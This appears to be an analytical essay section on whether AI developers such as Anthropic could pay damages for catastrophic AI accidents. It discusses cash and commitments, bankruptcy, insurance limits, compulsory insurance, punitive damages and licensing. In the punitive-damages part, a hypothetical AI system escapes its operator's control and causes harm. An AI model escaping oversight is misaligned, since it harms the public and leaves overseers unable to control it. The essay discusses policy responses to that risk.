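At the end of December 2025, the month Trout's article appeared, Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Paying a $20 billion judgment would have used nearly all of it.

Nine months later Anthropic had $131.8 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The November share sale brought in about $79.4 billion more, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The total is roughly $237 billion, before fees and the company's spending since September, so Anthropic could now pay more than eleven times the $20 billion.

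But Anthropic has already promised to spend much more than it has. The Tech Portal puts its commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Other counts are lower because some of the agreements are conditional. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of about $450 billion in cloud contracts, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. In normal times Anthropic would pay much of this from revenue, which was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year at that rate.

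Injury lawsuits can take years, so victims depend on what a developer has left when the verdict comes. Anthropic's cash grew almost twelvefold in less than eleven months, but its commitments are large enough that it could also spend that cash quickly.

### Losses of $100 billion and $1 trillion

If Anthropic's business survived the accident, the company could pay $100 billion and the $69.8 billion due within the year, and have about $67 billion left. Its cash at the end of September would not have been enough to do this.

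The accident might also end the business. Suppose customers leave, and Anthropic goes bankrupt with its $237 billion intact. American bankruptcy law would let it break its contracts for computing power, but the suppliers could then claim their losses as unsecured creditors, alongside the victims. The suppliers' claims would be smaller than the contracts' full value, because they could rent the computers to somebody else. The table shows the share of their damages that victims would receive if those claims came to $200 billion. That figure is only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out secured debts, bankruptcy costs and any assets other than cash.

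| Damages | Victims are the only creditors | Suppliers also claim $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 79% |
| $1 trillion | 24% | 20% |

A company with more than twice as much cash as it owes its victims can still fail to pay them in full if the accident also leaves it unable to honor its other contracts.

On Trout's figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each probably pay $100 billion, given time, because they have other profitable businesses. None of them had $1 trillion in assets. (He describes the assets as net of debts, but the pages he cites are for total assets. More recent accounts for these four companies, OpenAI and xAI are not checked here.)

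### What market value is worth after a disaster

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and its value rose to around $2 trillion on the first day of trading. Victims of a $1 trillion disaster couldn't collect directly from that value, because the shares belong to the shareholders and victims can't seize them. Market value helps victims only if the company can still sell new shares or borrow, or if victims receive shares in a reorganization, as the Johns-Manville trust did.

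Either way, the company's ability to pay depends on the value that remains after the disaster. Subtracting the $237 billion in cash from $1.5 trillion, and ignoring debts, leaves about $1.26 trillion that investors were paying for everything else, mainly future profits. If a disaster destroyed 90 percent of that, the company would be worth about $363 billion, including its cash. To pay for an accident that did $1 trillion of harm, it would have to retain about 60 percent of that $1.26 trillion afterward.

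It is hard to imagine an AI developer paying for a catastrophe out of later earnings if its main product caused the accident. BP could keep selling oil after Deepwater Horizon, but an AI developer might have to withdraw the model that earns most of its revenue. Google and Amazon are better placed because they could lose their AI business and still earn money from advertising or retail.

Market value matters more for incentives than for compensation. In the example, the disaster alone costs shareholders about $1.14 trillion, and damages take the remaining $363 billion. Shareholders lose $1.5 trillion over an accident that did $1 trillion of harm, although victims recover only 36% of their losses. A judgment-proof developer can therefore still have a strong reason to be careful, as long as outsiders trace the harm to it and customers react. Trout points out that Shavell's model omits this effect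 because it counts only a firm's current assets, not its future profits.

The problem returns if the harm is much larger than the company's value. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $15 billion because a rival would release its model first, and a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm and wipe out the developer's entire $1.5 trillion value. The extra month is worthwhile for shareholders only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point, but it is worthwhile for society if it lowers the chance by more than 0.15 points. Society's threshold is probably lower still, since the rival gains some of what the developer loses. The race that Trout emphasizes makes caution more expensive, and limited liability caps what shareholders gain from it.

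If a $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt a developer, the developer has a financial incentive to prevent the disaster but none to build a system that could stop the damage from reaching $5 trillion.

### Small developers, open weights and firms that build on others' models

Small developers are much closer to the firms in Shavell's model. According to Trout, in mid-2025 Imbue had yearly revenue of less than $10 million, Mistral about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million. Their value lay mostly in software and in their staff, who can leave at any time and whom a bankruptcy trustee can't sell. California, where much of the industry works, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trout expects insurance to help most with inability to pay at companies like these.

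Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't switch off those copies, so nearly all the precautions it can take come before release. It may also earn nothing from the copies, in which case it can't pass an insurance premium on to the people who use them.

Suppose publishing a model carries a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so a rich company held fully liable would publish only if it gained at least that much. A group with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $50,000. Liability could therefore discourage the publishers best able to pay and have almost no effect on the others. If the group is in another country, victims may have trouble collecting even the $5 million.

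Many companies don't develop their own models. A firm with ten employees might sell a medical chatbot that runs on Claude. The firm probably couldn't pay for a serious accident, but its victims might also have a claim against Anthropic, just as Real Water's customers collected from retailers. Anthropic can monitor how its customers use the model and cut them off, which gives it more control than the oil companies in Brooks's study had over their contractors. If the chatbot instead runs on an open-weight model from a small publisher, victims may find that neither company can pay.

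### What insurers cover

AI developers buy the same kinds of liability insurance as other technology companies. According to Trout, one type may pay when faulty software costs a customer money, another when a product containing AI injures someone, and some cyber policies when AI creates a security flaw. Few policies mention AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor. Brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the harm that AI had caused so far, such as false information from chatbots.

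Even so, insurance can fall short of what a developer owes. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover.

Much less insurance is available for catastrophes. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Like Real Water's policy, they also cap what the insurer pays for any single error, no matter how many people sue. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic AI accidents.

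Insurers are now writing broad AI exclusions into ordinary policies and selling separate AI cover, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The change could improve safety, because an insurer that knowingly covers an AI system has more reason to examine it than one that covers it by accident. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may be unable to get such cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

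The warning is plausible, but it isn't a forecast. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over omissions. By Trout's figures, all American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, which also has to support their policies against every other kind of loss. The $20 billion that a single company might be able to insure is less than a tenth of Anthropic's cash. For Anthropic, then, insurance would add fairly little to what victims could collect, and its main benefit would have to come from insurers' inspections.

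A developer can also set up its own insurance company, called a captive. A captive holds money for victims only if the developer puts money into it, and it brings in no outside inspector. We have not checked whether any large AI developer has a captive or has set money aside for claims in some other way.

### Contracts and investors

A developer's contracts can limit what it owes its customers, but they bind only people who accept them. If someone used an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer's terms would not bind patients who had never agreed to them. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes Anthropic's warning that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient".

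Sellers also reports that the prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses without limit. Any that Anthropic has given would add to its liabilities.

Anthropic's relationship with its largest investors has a bigger effect on what victims could collect. Amazon and Google each own shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. They could lose those shares but would owe nothing for harm Anthropic caused. If Google had built Claude itself, victims could have claimed against Google's other assets too. Both companies also hold nonvoting shares, which makes it harder to argue that they control Anthropic.

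Both companies are also major suppliers of computing power to Anthropic. thezvi quotes contracts worth $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, under which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computers. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the two would lose money as shareholders but could file claims as creditors, competing with the victims for the same cash. Nothing suggests that they chose this arrangement to avoid liability, since investing in a growing company and selling it computing power are both ordinary business.

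A developer could also put its most dangerous work into a thinly capitalized subsidiary or give it to a contractor. This section does not examine whether any developer does this.

### Trout's plan for compulsory insurance

In 2024 Trout proposed a liability rule for what he calls critical AI occurrences, meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether they involved something like a biological weapon or the power grid. The developer alone would be liable for such an event, even if it had been careful, but only up to a cap. It would also have to carry insurance.

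Making only the developer liable is meant to make insurance cheaper and more plentiful. If victims could also sue the cloud company and the business using the model, insurers would have to hold money in reserve for all three. Trout also thinks developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, particularly when AI systems act with little human supervision.

He wants the insurance to be compulsory partly because the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium due this year is harder to ignore than a possible verdict in ten years. In his 2025 article, he adds that a single specialized insurer would be best, ideally one the developers own together. It would cover a few large developers for catastrophes only, and a developer could not satisfy the law by using its own captive insurer. He sees less need to require insurance for everyday failures,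 because customers already avoid unreliable products.

One objection is that insurers don't know what to charge, since there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Trout replies that they can model how an accident might unfold, as they do for nuclear plants, and send engineers to inspect. But reactors change slowly, whereas Anthropic's prospectus, according to CBS News, acknowledges that new AI models could arrive too fast for the company itself to evaluate. An insurer that couldn't keep up might charge every developer the same premium, however careful it was.

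Trout's argument for the cap assumed it would be well above what a developer owns, but Anthropic's cash alone now exceeds the $200 billion he mentioned. After a $1 trillion disaster, a $200 billion cap could therefore leave victims with less than they would get without one. Commercial insurers could supply only about a tenth of that sum, so the developer or the government would have to provide most of the money. Trout would have the government cover losses that private insurers can't.

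Holding only the developer liable is risky for victims if the developer is small. If its insurance has lapsed, victims can't seek compensation from a richer company that used the model. The rule is safe only if a regulator checks the insurance before the developer releases anything, which is hard when the developer publishes its weights from abroad.

If a developer could pay $20 billion itself, insurance also reduces how much it stands to lose. According to Trout, the law professor Gabriel Weil would therefore have insurance pay only after the developer's own assets are gone. After a $100 billion accident, ordinary cover would leave Anthropic paying $80 billion, while Weil's version would leave it paying the full $100 billion. Weil's version preserves the developer's incentive to prevent accidents but gives the insurer less reason to inspect the developer, because the insurer would pay only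 in the very worst cases.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in compulsory AI insurance, although he states that it did not fund his research. In December 2025, he described an insurance requirement as something policymakers had yet to create. He cites New York's RAISE Act and a California bill as recognizing that AI could cause catastrophes, but not as requiring insurance. I have not checked whether these or any other laws or bills require AI developers to carry insurance or hold minimum assets.

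### Weil's punitive damages

Some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. A disaster that killed most people or destroyed the legal system would leave no court to award damages and few people to collect them. thezvi remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Liability for such a disaster gives a rich developer no more reason to be careful than a poor one, because neither would have to pay.

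Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making developers pay earlier, when a related but smaller accident happens. Suppose an AI system escapes its operator's control and does $20 million of damage, and the same kind of failure could have caused a disaster that no one could pay for. The developer would owe the $20 million plus punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

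Suppose that in any year a system has a 5 percent chance of causing the $20 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $500 million a year. A court could make the developer bear that cost by adding $10 billion in punitive damages to the smaller accident, since 5 percent of $10 billion is $500 million. Now suppose a safety program costing $100 million a year would halve both risks. The program would save the developer only $500,000 a year under ordinary damages, but about $250 million with the punitive damages added, so the developer would then pay for it.

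This method of setting punitive damages depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the damages should be $100 billion. If it is 1 in 100, they should be $1 trillion, which Anthropic couldn't pay. Experts' estimates of these risks differ by more than a factor of ten, and a jury would have to choose a number.

The smaller accidents may also have different causes from the disaster. If a developer halves the number of small accidents without making the disaster less likely, its expected payments still fall by half. A court could respond by doubling the punitive damages for each small accident, but it would first have to notice that the risk of disaster hadn't fallen too. And if the disaster happens before any smaller accident, the developer never pays those damages.

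Another obstacle is that the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of at least ten times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. Here the ratio is 500 to 1. Supporters could point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a large award partly because of the harm the defendant could have caused. They would still have to persuade judges to apply that reasoning to a 1 in 10,000 risk.

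Punitive damages also have no effect on a developer that has already lost everything, as the verdicts against Real Water showed. Insurance could pay these damages, but California doesn't let companies insure against them, so its legislature would have to change that rule.

Trout suggests that the government could instead charge developers a yearly premium for the risks no private insurer can cover. In the example, the developer would pay $500 million a year, which amounts to a tax on risk. The government would not have to wait for a smaller accident before collecting the money, and could spend it on safety research. But officials would have to estimate the same unknown probability for every developer, every year.

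### Licenses and audits

A regulator could forbid developers to release a model until it had passed certain safety tests. Such a rule doesn't depend on the developer's assets, so it suits harms that nobody could pay for. It also suits open-weight models, because nobody can control them after release. For a large developer, losing its license would be a bigger threat than damages, because it would lose the future profits that make up most of its market value.

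The main difficulty, as with other safety rules, is that officials don't know enough. Trout argues that government agencies lack resources and that insurers may currently be better at this kind of supervision, although he doesn't think insurance can fully replace regulation. He expects the two to help each other, because regulators can write better rules once insurers have studied the risks.

Independent audits might supply some of the missing knowledge. According to thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow its development of more powerful models unless the rest of the industry does too. An audit is also of limited value if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who wants to be hired again and loses little if the model later causes a disaster.

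An insurer has more reason than a regulator to be strict, because it would lose its own money. But it has no financial reason to care about losses above the policy limit. An insurer whose policy paid up to $20 billion would press a developer to prevent accidents, but it would gain nothing from a precaution that kept a $100 billion disaster from growing to $1 trillion. A license could require that precaution, if the regulator knew enough to ask for it.
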